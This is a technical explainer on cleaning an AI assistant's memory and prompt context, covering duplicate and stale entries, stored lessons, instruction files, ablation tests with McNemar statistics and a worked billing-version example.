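Schelpe tested whether removing duplicates changes answers by running four models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions with and without the duplicates. Five judge models compared the answers. In a collection built to contain many copies, removing them cut the text by 72%, and most of the judges rated 2% to 3.5% of the answer pairs as materially different, depending on the model. In a more ordinary collection, removing duplicates cut the text by 14%, and 1.5% to 4.5% of the pairs were rated materially different.

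Schelpe then reviewed pairs that the judges had flagged and dismissed most of the differences as matters of phrasing or faulty questions, which lowered every rate to about 1.5% or less. In the test with many copies, the models met the study's safety threshold only after this review. Schelpe works for a company that makes deduplication software, so the rates from before the review, which are still low, are safer to use.

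Removing duplicates also made responses on one serving system arrive 20% sooner when the software retrieved 15 passages and 44% sooner when it retrieved 50, although the 50-passage test deliberately included three copies of every passage. The study measured whether answers changed but did not measure their accuracy. Its results and those of Ross and colleagues support deleting exact copies to save tokens, but give little reason to expect better answers about uncontested facts.

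### Why near-copies are harder

Byte-by-byte comparison would leave all three billing entries in place, because it treats entries as different if even a title, date or word differs. Schelpe found that exact matching caught 5.8% of 13,197 real user prompts as duplicates, while a looser method caught 31.3%.

Looser methods often compare short runs of consecutive words. The Jaccard similarity of two texts is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in both together. Consider three entries:

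- "Billing service in production runs version 2.3"
- "Billing service in production runs version 2.4"
- "Prod still has billing on 2.3"

The first two sentences each contain five three-word runs. They share four of these, out of six different runs, so their similarity is 4/6, or 0.67. The first and third share none, so their similarity is 0. A program that treats anything above 0.6 as a duplicate would merge the first two, even though the second corrects the first, and would miss that the third repeats the first. If it kept the older of the merged pair, it would delete the current value and leave two entries with the obsolete value.

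Metales and colleagues used the same threshold with five-word runs, taken from the first 2,000 characters of each news article. Their detector caught 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites by three language models. A model's summary is much more like a rewrite than a reprint. In a simulated news stream, showing a judge model only one report from each detected group of copies reduced the share of copied lies it accepted by 10 to 24 points, and the share of true claims it accepted by at most 4.2 points. The filter made no difference when a model had reworded the copies.

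Comparing texts by meaning catches more rewrites, but two independent reports of one event also have similar meanings. A filter that merges them deletes a real confirmation, and perhaps the version the model would have understood best. Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing names, dates, figures and quotations, because an independent report usually adds new ones. This method caught 81% to 91% of the models' rewrites and wrongly flagged only 1 of 100 independent reports. But it caught only 17% of the real articles that shared a source with an earlier one, since journalists tend to add details. It also can't distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied" if everything else matches.

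Unlike a news reader, software that writes the summaries can record which log line each one came from. It could then recognise E2 and E3 as copies of E1 whatever their wording.

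## Whole tasks with and without injected summaries

The experiments on stale, contradictory and duplicated entries mostly planted one kind of fault and counted wrong answers. A team can't use those counts to decide whether to leave its assistant's memory on, because real entries help with some tasks and hurt others. Researchers have therefore also run agents on whole tasks, such as issuing a refund or fixing a bug, with and without the entries. The results range from large gains to small losses, and the gains are largest when the agent has no other way to get the information.

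### Gains, losses and luck

An average score can hide harm, because entries that fix ten tasks and break ten others leave it unchanged. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, counted the two effects separately. They ran an agent three times on each task without stored lessons and took the majority result. Then they ran it with lessons and measured

Gain = P(success with lessons | majority failure without them)

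Regression = P(failure with lessons | majority success without them)

The agent used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and attempted 821 test tasks in eight suites. The suites covered household chores, science experiments and Minecraft crafting in text simulations, errands in simulated apps, and customer service for an online shop. The lessons came from the agent's own attempts at 38 to 54 training tasks of each type. Three systems in the table are published methods of writing lessons, and WikiTrace is the team's own. The last two columns show totals across the suites, averaged over three trials.

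| System | Average score | Gained, of 172 tasks usually failed | Lost, of 649 tasks usually solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lessons | 79.5 | – | – |
| ExpeL | 80.3 | 62 | 64 |
| AWM | 81.6 | 61 | 53 |
| ReasoningBank | 81.7 | 66 | 53 |
| WikiTrace's lessons without source links | 87.0 | 98 | 39 |
| WikiTrace | 90.2 | 113 | 26 |

Most of the losses in the first three systems could be due to chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without lessons, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved, averaged over the suites. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time will solve it in at least two of three runs about 90% of the time, but its next run will still fail one time in five. A Regression of 9.7% is therefore no evidence of harm. The published methods had a Regression of about 9.7% or higher, compared with 6.5% for WikiTrace's lessons alone and 4.5% for the full system. Reruns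 also turn some failures into successes. WikiTrace's Gain was 35 points above the Gain from rerunning without lessons, and the published methods' Gain was 7 to 14 points above it.

If f is the share of tasks that the agent usually fails without lessons, the lessons change the number of tasks solved by

f × Gain − (1 − f) × Regression

Here f was 0.21, so each point of Regression lowered the success rate nearly four times as much as a point of Gain raised it. ExpeL recovered 36% of the tasks that usually failed and lost 10% of those that usually succeeded, so the gains and losses cancelled out. As agents get better on their own, f shrinks, and even rare errors from stored lessons can outweigh the benefit.

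These tests suited stored lessons well because the training and test tasks came from the same simulations. The rules of those simulations never changed, so no lesson could go stale.

### Failures after following a lesson

Lee and colleagues also examined 355 failures on tasks that the agent had solved in all three runs without lessons. They had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, compare each failed run with a successful one and assign a cause.

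| Cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The lesson was wrong | 70 |
| The agent applied a sound lesson to the wrong kind of task | 41 |
| The agent misused a sound, relevant lesson | 45 |
| The agent followed a sound lesson when the store held a better one | 28 |
| No link to any lesson | 171 |

In the first four groups, which make up 52% of the failures, the agent had followed a lesson. One task was to look at a vase under a desk lamp. Such tasks end only when the lamp is lit and the agent is holding the object, but ExpeL's lesson was that the object could also be next to the lamp. In a run that ExpeL had used to write the lesson, the lamp was on by turn 4 with a pencil beside it, but the task ended only at turn 8, when the agent picked up the pencil. With the lesson in its prompt, the agent lit the lamp, left the vase on the desk and declared the task finished.

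Another failure came from a sound lesson about replying to people who text to ask for information. On a new task, a man called Ronald had texted to ask for an Amazon order and a payment request. The agent did both, then sent him a confirmation nobody had asked for, which caused it to fail the test.

The 52% depends on a judge that was not blinded to the presence of the lessons in the prompt or to the run's failure. It might sometimes have attributed a chance failure to a lesson. Giving the same judge failed runs whose prompts never contained the lessons, as a placebo, would show how often this happens.

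*Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found far less harm from stored entries. Compared with runs without memory, runs with memory gained between 17.3 and 20.4 tasks on average and lost between 15.3 and 21.4. Two sets of runs without memory differed from each other by about as much, 18.1 tasks in each direction. The agent made harmful use of an entry in only one of 87 failures on tasks that all four runs without memory had solved. Of the 383 runs in which an entry helped, 89 still failed.

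The two studies used different tasks and standards of evidence, so the share of failures that stored entries cause is still uncertain. In both studies, much of the apparent harm had no visible connection to any entry.

### Links back to the original record

The agent could have caught the problem with the lamp lesson if it could have read the record of the pencil run. WikiTrace makes this possible by linking each lesson to a summary of why the original run succeeded or failed, and to the full record of that run. It never merges, edits or deletes lessons, which avoids the errors that build up when a model keeps rewriting them.

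The agent starts with all the lessons in its prompt. Its instructions are to open a lesson's source if the lesson lacks a needed detail, comes from a failed run or conflicts with another lesson, and again whenever an action fails. It opened sources in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones. Access to the sources cut failures caused by wrong or misdirected lessons from 26 to 13. It helped most when an action had just failed and the agent was looking for a specific fact, such as the format of a command. In those cases, WikiTrace scored 17.3 points higher than the version without links.

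The links may not account for the whole 3.2-point difference in average score. The version without them also lacked the instruction to check lessons, and WikiTrace did better even in runs where the agent opened nothing. In those runs the agent reported using 19% to 28% fewer lessons, so the instruction alone may have made it more selective. The lessons themselves accounted for 7.5 of the 10.7 points gained over having no memory.

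Results with a second model, GLM-5.3-flash, were similar on the three suites tested. It averaged 71.2 without lessons, 90.9 with WikiTrace's lessons and 92.7 with the links as well. With AWM it averaged 68.2, which is worse than without lessons.

On the crafting and science tasks, lessons from failed runs alone led to higher scores than lessons from successful runs alone, and using both led to the highest scores. But without links, lessons from failed runs also produced the highest Regression, at more than 9%. The links lowered it to 7.1% on crafting and 8.9% on science.

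WikiTrace costs 1.17 times as much per task as the same lessons without links. It also puts every lesson in the prompt, which works for 50 training runs with at most three lessons each but won't work for many thousands of lessons. Even before the context window fills up, showing every entry can be less effective than showing only the relevant ones. In *Remember When It Matters* (2026), an agent given its whole store at every step beat one with no store, but scored 2.8 points below an agent given only the entries relevant at each step.

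### Tasks that need an earlier session

In *When Does Memory Help?*, Mishra and Mishra (2026) built customer support, IT operations and personal assistance tasks that are impossible without stored information. For example, a customer might agree on a partial refund in one session, and the agent has to issue it in a later session without being told the amount again. Software checked that the needed fact appeared nowhere in the later session's inputs or tools.

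Without memory, GPT-4.1 mini completed none of these tasks. With memory, it completed 55% to 100% of the tasks that needed a single fact, depending on the subject and the type of memory. Memory cannot lower a success rate of zero, so the useful comparison is between types of memory. Their success rates differed most when a fact had changed between sessions. The table gives the range of success rates on those tasks across three subjects and three models.

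| Type of memory | Success when the fact had changed |
|---|---|
| Full transcripts of earlier sessions | 100% |
| A summary that a model rewrites after each session | 80–100% |
| A list of facts in which new values replace old ones | 70–100% |
| Search for similar passages | 30–95% |

Search did badly because it returned old and new values together. Rewriting the summary worked well here, but each series had only four to six sessions, too few for the gradual damage seen over hundreds of updates to appear.

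In 55 of the sessions that used search, the prompt contained the current value, but GPT-4.1 mini did not act on it in 25 of them (45%). The software counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's commands. A human checked 100 cases and disagreed with the software on seven, each time because the agent had used the value in another form. The true rate is therefore probably a little lower than 45%. Some of the unused values also had an obsolete version beside them, so this figure partly measures confusion between old and new values.

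Mishra and Mishra then added faulty records to the customer-support memory. Stale records at the higher of two rates lowered success by 25 points for a system that combined search with the fact list (p = 0.030 after correction for multiple tests) and by 20 points for the fact list alone, though the second drop was not significant after the correction. Contradictory records and rivals had small effects, none significant. But with only ten series of sessions per condition, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

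Full transcripts were reliable on changed facts but raised the cost of a session from $0.00046 to $0.00126, while the fact list raised it to only $0.00066. How a team builds its memory can matter more than the type it chooses. When a model replaced hand-written rules for extracting facts, success on IT tasks that needed several facts fell from 100% to 40%.

Two newer models also completed no customer-support tasks without memory. When facts had changed, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 75% of tasks with search and all of them with summaries or the fact list. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 75% even with full transcripts. It quoted the right refund but asked for a supervisor's confirmation, because only its own earlier messages showed any approval. The benchmark scored this as a failure, though many shops would want an agent to check.

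Another way to measure what memory contributes is to erase or replace it partway through a task. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) tested an agent trained to keep notes by blanking them, or swapping in notes from another task of the same type, when its working context was first cleared. Success fell by 14.1 points on average with blank notes and by 11.5 points with swapped notes. The swapped notes may have done less harm because tasks of the same type share procedures, but on research tasks they lowered success by 16.7 points.

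### Instruction files for coding agents

A coding agent can often learn what an instruction file says by reading the rest of the project. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether such files help. They used 300 bug reports from well-known Python projects and 138 tasks from 12 less popular projects whose developers had written instruction files. Four combinations of coding agent and model, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5 and Codex with GPT-5.2, tried each task once per condition. An attempt succeeded if its code passed hidden tests.

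| Comparison | Change in success (points) | p |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written file against no file, well-known projects | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Model-written file against no file, less popular projects | −2 | 0.37 |
| Developers' file against no file, less popular projects | +2.4 | 0.21 |

The developers' files did better than the model-written ones (p = 0.038), but this is weak evidence because it is the strongest result of four comparisons. Cost rose more clearly, by about 20%, because the agents took more steps.

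The agents did follow the instructions in the files. They used the package tool uv 1.6 times per task when a file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Nearly all the files written by three of the four models contained an overview of the project, but these overviews did not help agents find the right file sooner. A model-written overview mostly repeats what the agent can already see in the project's folders.

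Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran a smaller test with newer models and three attempts per task.

| Instructions | Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 (15 tasks) | Codex, GPT-5.5 (17 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 58.8% |
| Whole file in the prompt | 55.6% | 56.9% |
| Separate files to open when needed | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The study had too few tasks to reliably detect even a 30-point effect, and most were tasks that an agent either always passed or always failed. Khatri's review of four near misses is more informative. In each, the agent had made an engineering mistake that no fact in the file would have prevented.

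One file, which contained a warning that the project's full test suite takes more than 20 minutes, did seem to save time. With the warning in the prompt, Claude Code ran the full suite 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. This pattern comes from only five tasks and could be due to chance.

Both studies scored whether the code passed its tests, a measure that misses much of what teams put in these files. McMillan's file would have looked useless by that measure, even though Claude Code wrote the required comment only when the file included the instruction to write it.

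### A model's own earlier replies

Chat history also often contains more than the next answer needs. Huang and colleagues took 350 real conversations of five to ten rounds from two public collections, WildChat and ShareLM. Four models, including GPT-5.2, answered each user message after the first with different amounts of history. GPT-5 then compared each answer with the one written from the full history. GPT-5's judgments of quality matched a human's in 74 of 80 cases.

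| History in the prompt | Models with comparable quality |
|---|---|
| User's messages and a one-sentence summary of each reply | 3 of 4 |
| Only the last exchange | 3 of 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 of 4 |
| Nothing | 0 of 4 |

"Comparable" is used loosely here and includes results that were significantly worse, as long as the confidence intervals were no more than 10 points apart. But the shorter histories used about an eighth of the text. They worked partly because 36.4% of the user messages could be answered without any history.

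Earlier replies sometimes made later answers worse. In one conversation, a user asked for code to group data with a method called UMAP and later asked for t-SNE instead. When the prompt included the model's UMAP code, the model copied a distance setting from it into the t-SNE code, which caused a bug. It avoided the bug when the UMAP code was left out. The team's classifier found at least one case of such carry-over in 59 of 150 conversations.

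However, the replies in these histories came from the original collections. GPT-4 models wrote the ones in WildChat, so GPT-5.2 was repeating an older model's mistakes. Huang and colleagues also ran a version in which each model read its own replies. Those replies were often unnecessary, since leaving them out made little difference to quality, but this doesn't show that a current model's replies do net harm.

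### Design discussions

Added information can also make a discussion cover fewer options. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) had teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents design ten pieces of software. Some teams received material from an earlier team, such as its transcript, its code or a list of the options it had rejected. A model then checked how many of the known design trade-offs each team had discussed.

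For a rate limiter, which caps how many requests a user can send, teams without added material discussed 3% of the trade-offs because they went straight to a standard solution. The list of rejected options raised this to 70%. For software that manages a database on a cluster of machines, the transcript lowered the share discussed from 48% to 26%. Of 60 comparisons, seven showed a significant improvement and 11 a significant decline. Six of the seven improvements were on the rate limiter, and the declines were spread over seven other tasks.

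Vigraham concludes that added material helps when a team explores little without it, and reports a correlation of −0.82 between coverage without material and the best improvement from it. Nearly all of that correlation comes from one task, the rate limiter, and across the other nine it is only about −0.23. The correlation also disappeared (−0.07) when Vigraham made teams explore less by prescribing a solution. An unrelated document raised coverage on the rate limiter to 39%, so part of the benefit there did not depend on the material's content.

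Discussing fewer trade-offs isn't necessarily worse. A team that receives working code has less reason to debate alternatives, and the study did not measure how good the final designs were.

### Testing a prompt

Published averages can't show what a particular set of entries does to a particular assistant, but a team can measure that directly. An ablation removes one part of a system and reruns the same tasks with everything else fixed. For a block of injected entries, the procedure is:

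1. Collect at least 100 real requests with answers that someone can check. Khatri's simulations suggest that detecting a 10-point difference takes 120 to 200 tasks.
2. Run every request with and without the block, keeping the model, instructions, tools and scoring the same. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends at least three conditions for memory. Filler of the same length is a useful third.
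3. Repeat each run three or five times and take the majority result. One search-based memory in the tests by Mishra and Mishra scored 45%, 90% and 75% on three repeats.
4. Count the requests that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

Repeating a request makes its result steadier, but the request still counts as only one data point. Khatri writes that more repeats barely help, although in the same simulations, increasing the repeats from three to ten raised the chance of detecting a 15-point effect from 13% to 58%.

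Suppose 100 requests give these results:

| | Right with the block | Wrong with the block |
|---|---|---|
| Right without the block | 70 | 14 |
| Wrong without the block | 1 | 15 |

Accuracy is 84% without the block and 71% with it. To check whether luck could explain the difference, an exact McNemar test looks only at the 15 requests whose result changed. If the block had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1, in either direction, is

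p = 2 × (1 + 15) / 2¹⁵ = 32 / 32,768 ≈ 0.001

The 1 is the number of ways to get no gains, and the 15 is the number of ways to get exactly one. Chance is therefore a poor explanation. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a split of 6 to 1 for one of its comparisons, which gives p = 0.125, too high to rule out chance.

The test allows for ordinary variation between reruns, because chance is as likely to produce a gain as a loss. This is true only if the team chose the requests without looking at the results. If it had kept only requests that the assistant solved without the block, every change would be a loss, and even a harmless block would look damaging.

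To find the cause, the team can remove one entry at a time, along with any copies of the same fact, and rerun the requests. Asking the model which entry misled it is unreliable. Many entries will also seem harmful only by chance. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* removed 111 passages one at a time from the assistant's side of 30 conversations and regenerated the final reply more than 3,000 times. Removing a passage changed accuracy by 25 points or more in 16 cases, but chance alone would have produced about nine. On average, removing a passage made almost no difference, so a few passages probably did most of the harm.

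Testing each of the seven billing entries on all 100 requests, with three repeats, would take 2,100 runs. Using only the 15 requests whose result changed cuts that to 315. Because the team picked those requests for their results, this smaller test can only suggest which entry is at fault. A second McNemar test on new requests, with and without that entry, can then confirm whether removing it helps.

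## Cleaning the prompt before the model reads it

Once a test has identified a harmful entry, a team can delete it by hand. But an assistant builds a new prompt for every question, and later prompts will contain new stale entries and copies, so software has to do most of the cleaning. It can record where each fact came from, merge copies, retire replaced values, select what the question needs, look up anything that may have changed, and label what goes into the prompt. Each step relies on the ones before it. If the software initially records staging version 2.5 as a production version, every later step will treat it as the newest production version.

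### What to record with each entry

Four fields make the later steps possible:

- *Subject*: what the entry describes, precisely enough to separate it from its rivals, such as "billing, production, version".
- *Source*: the log line or message that the fact came from, so that software can recognise reworded copies.
- *Time checked*: when someone or something last observed the value, which can be days before the software wrote the summary.
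- *Expiry*: when the assistant should stop relying on the value without checking it again.

A team can set an entry's expiry time based on how often the fact changes. If changes come at random at a rate of λ per day, the chance that an entry is still true after t days is e^(−λt). For a service that gets a new version every five days on average, λ is 0.2, so an entry about the current version is 82% likely to be true after one day and 67% after two. To keep that chance at 95% or more, the entry has to expire after −ln(0.95)/0.2 days, or about six hours. Facts that change on a schedule don't need this estimate. For example, an on-call entry can expire when the shift ends.

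Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each stored memory came from, and lets a team return to an earlier version. The log helps a team trace a bad entry, but the session that wrote a memory may not be the one that checked the fact.

The fields take up little space, but they are easy to fill in wrongly, especially the subject. If the same subject is entered as "billing, production, version" in one summary and "payments, live release" in another, the software will never compare the two facts.

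### Merging copies

Merging duplicates is simple if every entry names its source. The software groups entries with the same subject and source, keeps one from each group, and dates it by the original check. It has to do this before it compares dates, or a late copy of E1 could look newer than E4.

When sources aren't recorded, software has to compare the text. According to *The Field Guide to AI Memory*, a guide from the vendor MemoryPlugin, the memory system mem0 compares hashes (short codes computed from the text), which finds only exact copies. *FadeMem* (2026) finds stored entries that resemble a new one, then has a model label whether the two entries are compatible, they contradict each other, or one contains the other. In the last case, a model merges them and compresses the details.

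Using a model to merge similar summaries catches rewordings but requires a call for every similar pair. Each merge also rewrites the text again, which can drop a qualifier. And if the prompt contains only "Production: 2.3" twice, nothing in it shows whether the second entry is a copy or a separate check. Keeping the original wording preserves the qualifiers, and listing the sources behind it shows whether a value was copied or checked again.

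### Choosing the current value in code

Retiring an entry means marking it inactive, so it stays in the store as history but no longer enters prompts as a current fact. In *Don't Ask the LLM to Track Freshness*, Reddy and Challaram (2026) argued that ordinary code should decide which value is current. They used the same benchmark as Poikarayil and colleagues, which consists of numbered statements where the highest number marks the newest statement.

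For each question, a keyword search picked ten statements. In the direct method, GPT-4o-mini read the statements and the rule about numbers, then answered. In the other method, the model only listed the statements that could answer the question, and a line of Python chose the one with the highest number.

| Length of the history (tokens) | Model answers directly | Model lists, code chooses | Gain (points) |
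|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 63% | 71% | 8 |
| 32,000 | 70% | 78% | 8 |
| 64,000 | 75% | 81% | 6 |
| 262,000 | 61% | 82% | 21 |

The average gain was 10.8 points. With the larger GPT-4o, the listing method averaged 94.8%. Published scores for complete memory systems on this task are far lower, such as 18% for Mem0 and 7% for Zep. But those are general-purpose products, and Reddy and Challaram built the benchmark's rule into their code.

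The comparison doesn't show that the code caused the gain, because the two methods also used different prompts, output formats and temperatures. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, was 0.7 for the direct method and 0 for the other. Reddy and Challaram acknowledged this limitation, and Poikarayil and colleagues also raised it.

In a later revision, Reddy and Challaram ran a more controlled test. In both conditions, the model listed the candidates in the same way at temperature 0, and then either code or a model chose among them. Choosing with code added only 2.0 points on average and nothing at 262,000 tokens, where the original gap had been largest. On the 205 questions with at least two candidates, code was right 95.6% of the time and the model 89.8%.

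Most of the original gain therefore came from something other than the code. Listing the relevant statements first is a likely cause, but the experiments don't separate it from the changes in format and temperature. The benchmark also rarely offered more than two values to choose from. Code might have a larger advantage over a model when there are dozens of old values, as in Wang and Sun's tests.

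Code is still worth using for this step because it always makes the same choice from the same candidates, a team can test it separately, and it takes almost no compute. Giving it the right candidates is harder. Reddy and Challaram looked at about 30 wrong answers and found that roughly a quarter involved the wrong subject and another quarter came from differences in wording between the question and the statement.

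The rule also works only for questions about the present. On 45 questions about changed facts in realistic chats, the listing method scored 57.8% and the direct method 64.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. The listing method failed on five questions that the direct method answered correctly. Three needed a yes or no, one asked for the previous value, and one required combining several values. Retired entries should stay in the store because someone who asks which version ran on Monday needs E1.

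### Conflicts that dates can't settle

A rule that always keeps the latest entry does so even when there is no good reason to prefer it. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a program that leaves some disputes open. It made 67.8% fewer wrong replacements than that rule on one benchmark and 45.3% fewer on another. Part of that reduction comes from deciding fewer cases. On the cases it did decide, its accuracy was higher on all three benchmarks, but the difference was significant only on a synthetic one.

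FadeMem's rule shows another difficulty. When two entries conflict, it multiplies the strength of the older one by

exp(−ρ × d/W)

where d is the difference in age, W is a set number of days (d/W can't exceed 1) and ρ controls how strongly the new entry suppresses the old. If two entries have the same date, d is 0 and neither loses strength, which is reasonable for Ana and Ben. But with ρ = 1 and W = 30, Monday's version report would lose only about 6% of its strength to Wednesday's. A gradual penalty suits changing tastes better than version numbers, where the old value becomes wrong all at once.

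Keeping both sides of an open dispute works well if the software later records how it was resolved. In an experiment in *MoM* (2026), two reports placed an object in different locations, and nothing showed which was right until a later check. A system that stored both reports as a dispute mentioned the conflict every time before the check and gave the right location 97.9% of the time afterwards. With only the raw reports, the model identified the conflict in 96.4% of cases but gave the right location after the check in only 57.1%, because it had to work out the answer again for each question instead of using a saved result.

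MemoryPlugin argues for the opposite approach, which is to store everything and resolve conflicts only when someone asks a question. This avoids a model call for each new entry and can't erase a true fact by mistake. But the guide acknowledges that it works only if the search reliably ranks the current value above the old one. Retiring entries without deleting them has some of the advantages of both approaches, since a later correction can restore an entry that was retired by mistake.

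### Changes the rule can't see

None of these methods will detect a change that appears under another subject. For each subject, the rule returns the value of the newest entry filed under it. A remark that customers like the new invoice layout is filed under a different subject, so the rule doesn't consider it, however recent it is.

A team can record some dependencies between stored facts in advance. If its software knows that the invoice layout depends on the production version, it can mark the stored version as uncertain and check it again whenever news about the layout arrives. This works for the few dozen dependencies that engineers know about, but not for daily life, where nobody would think to record that a broken leg affects a cycling commute. Catching such cases takes a model-based check such as CUPMEM, which uses many more tokens.

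### When cutting does harm

After retiring old values, the software still has to choose which current facts to include. A shorter prompt helps only if the needed entry is still in it. Let the model's accuracy be a with the full prompt, s with a short prompt that contains the needed entry, and b without that entry. If the selection step misses the entry with probability m, cutting the prompt helps when

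(1 − m)s + mb > a

With invented values of a = 0.85, s = 0.95 and b = 0.10, the shorter prompt is better than the longer one only if the selection step misses the entry less than about 12% of the time.

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, provides evidence of what careless cutting can do. Nine models, ranging from a 1.2-billion-parameter Llama to DeepSeek-V3 and including GPT-4o-mini, carried out sequences of up to 32 operations. They kept several account balances up to date, followed one variable as its value changed, or applied a series of edits to a short string. Each sequence came in three forms:

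- *Natural*: one operation per message, with the whole history in the prompt.
- *Compressed*: the same messages, but with a brief record of the current state and only part of the history.
- *Padded*: all the operations in a single message. Despite the name, this tested the effect of removing the back-and-forth, not of adding filler.

Success fell each time the number of operations doubled. The slope is the change in the natural logarithm of the odds of success with each doubling.

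| Form | Slope per doubling | Odds after each doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | −0.44 | 0.64 times as high |
| Compressed | −0.69 | 0.50 times as high |
| Padded | −0.40 | 0.67 times as high |

Over the four doublings from 2 operations to 32, these slopes imply that the odds of success fall to about a sixth of their starting level with the full history and about a sixteenth with the compressed one. The difference in slope is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003). The padded form declined at about the same rate as the natural one but started lower, and the natural form did best at every length.

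Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline, not the length of the prompt. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because compression both shortened the prompt and removed some of the model's earlier work, which later steps depended on. A short record that kept every balance correctly might have done as well as the full history. The tasks were also synthetic, the models are now old, and the experiment did not remove obsolete or irrelevant text. The result is a good reason not to cut the history by age alone, but it isn't evidence against removing an entry that a newer one has replaced.

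### Tools from Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies sell tools that shorten an agent's prompt automatically:

| Tool | What happens to the text | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, tool-result clearing | A placeholder replaces old tool results | Above 100,000 input tokens by default |
| Anthropic, compaction | A readable summary replaces the conversation | Above 150,000 input tokens by default |
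| Anthropic, memory tool | The model saves notes in files outside the prompt and opens them when needed | When the model calls it |
| OpenAI, compaction | An encrypted item carries forward the earlier state | At a threshold the developer sets, or on request |

According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, clearing removes the oldest tool results first and keeps the latest three by default. The record of each call stays in the prompt, so the model can see what it looked up and repeat the call. Clearing needs no model call, but changing old text invalidates the cache that saves the start of the prompt from being processed again at full price. A developer can therefore require each clearing to remove a minimum number of tokens. When clearing is used with the memory tool, the model gets a warning as the prompt approaches the threshold, so that it can save anything important to its files.

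In September 2025, Anthropic's *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that clearing improved performance by 29% on an internal test of search agents and by 39% when combined with the memory tool. The announcement doesn't include the underlying scores. In a web-search test of 100 turns, clearing cut token use by 84% and let agents finish tasks that would otherwise have overrun the context window.

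In Anthropic's own demonstration in *Context Engineering*, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 read and compared eight documents of about 41,000 tokens each. Its prompt peaked at about 335,000 tokens with no tools, 169,000 with compaction and 173,000 with clearing. The clearing threshold was 30,000 tokens, but the prompt stayed above it because the settings kept the last four documents in full. With notes from an earlier session, an agent doing a follow-up task opened four documents instead of eight.

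Anthropic also checked what the summary had kept in the compaction run. It contained all three main facts but none of three obscure figures from the appendices. The missing figures are more informative than the main facts, which are weak evidence because the test only searched for short strings such as "18" and "killifish", and "killifish" was in the name of a file the agent had read. Anthropic's documentation warns that compaction is less suitable for tasks that need precise recall of early details or the exact state of many variables. The account balances in Mittal's test fit that description.

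Anthropic's *Compaction* gives developers some control over these losses by letting them write their own instructions for the summary. For example, developers can require the summary to keep the source of every value and the time the value was checked. Custom instructions completely replace the default prompt, so they must also cover the current state of the task and the next steps, or the agent may not continue from where it left off.

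OpenAI offers compaction during a normal request or through a separate service that returns a shorter version of the whole conversation. Because the compacted item is encrypted, a team can't read it to check whether it still contains version 2.3. The team has to ask the model questions that the team already knows the answers to, or keep its own records of important facts.

Fetch Rewards' *Experiment Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's compaction prevented the failures that overlong prompts had caused with GPT-5-mini. But the new test used GPT-5.4 models, which the company assumed had context windows of a million tokens instead of 400,000, so the larger windows may also have helped prevent failures. A request that succeeds can still return a wrong answer.

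OpenAI's guide to managing sessions presents trimming and summarising as ways to keep "yesterday's plan" from overriding today's request. This can work if the old plan is in the text they remove. But none of these tools compares a value with a newer one for the same subject. Clearing selects text by age, so it may remove a correct result and leave the model's own outdated note about it. A summary can repeat an obsolete value and omit the date that would show it is old. Teams still need to retire replaced values separately.

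### Live lookups and labels

Looking a value up again is the most reliable repair for facts that change often, if a tool can reach the original record. The software should decide when to do this, because models are poor at deciding. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Cheng et al., 2026) tested models on conflicts that the stored entries could not settle, and found that they were weakest at asking for the missing information.

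Each lookup adds delay and sometimes a fee, and it fails when the other system is down. It can also return a wrong answer, for example if Ana and Ben swap shifts in a chat and nobody updates the live schedule. When a lookup succeeds, the software should save the result with its source and time, and reuse it for later questions until it expires.

The remaining entries go into the prompt after their subject, source and time have been checked. Labels help a model weigh an entry but don't reliably stop it from using a bad one. *Your Agent's Memory Is a Software Supply Chain*, an article from AAIF, an industry foundation for agent software, reports a test in which a warning that stored text came from another agent reduced one kind of contamination from 88.8% to 33.3%. The article calls that a large improvement but a terrible security boundary. Removing a stale entry is safer, as Hu and Ramachandran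 found. Any versions that have to stay should normally be ordered from oldest to newest.

### The billing prompt after cleaning

The steps fit into a short procedure:

```
build_prompt(question, store, now):
    facts = []
    for subject in subjects_needed(question):    # one model call
        entries = active entries in store about subject
        entries = merge_same_source(entries)     # date = original check
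        entries = keep_newest(entries)           # keep ties and undated entries
        if entries are missing, undated, expired or contradictory:
            result = look_up(subject)
            if result exists:
                save result in store
                entries = [result]
        add entries to facts, with source and time checked
    return facts + question
```

Values that `keep_newest` removes stay in the store as history. Suppose someone asks at 16:00 on Wednesday which version of billing is in production and who is on call. The model call lists two subjects, the production version and the on-call engineer. The software recorded the four fields when it wrote the seven entries. Production versions expire after six hours.

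| Entry | Subject | Value | Original source and check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Production version | 2.3 | Deploy log, Mon 09:00 | Merged with E2 and E3, then retired |
| E2 | Production version | 2.3 | Deploy log, Mon 09:00 | Merged into E1 |
| E3 | Production version | 2.3 | Deploy log, Mon 09:00 | Merged into E1 |
| E4 | Production version | 2.4 | Deploy log, Wed 11:20 | Kept |
| E5 | Staging version | 2.5 | Staging log, Wed 14:10 | Left out |
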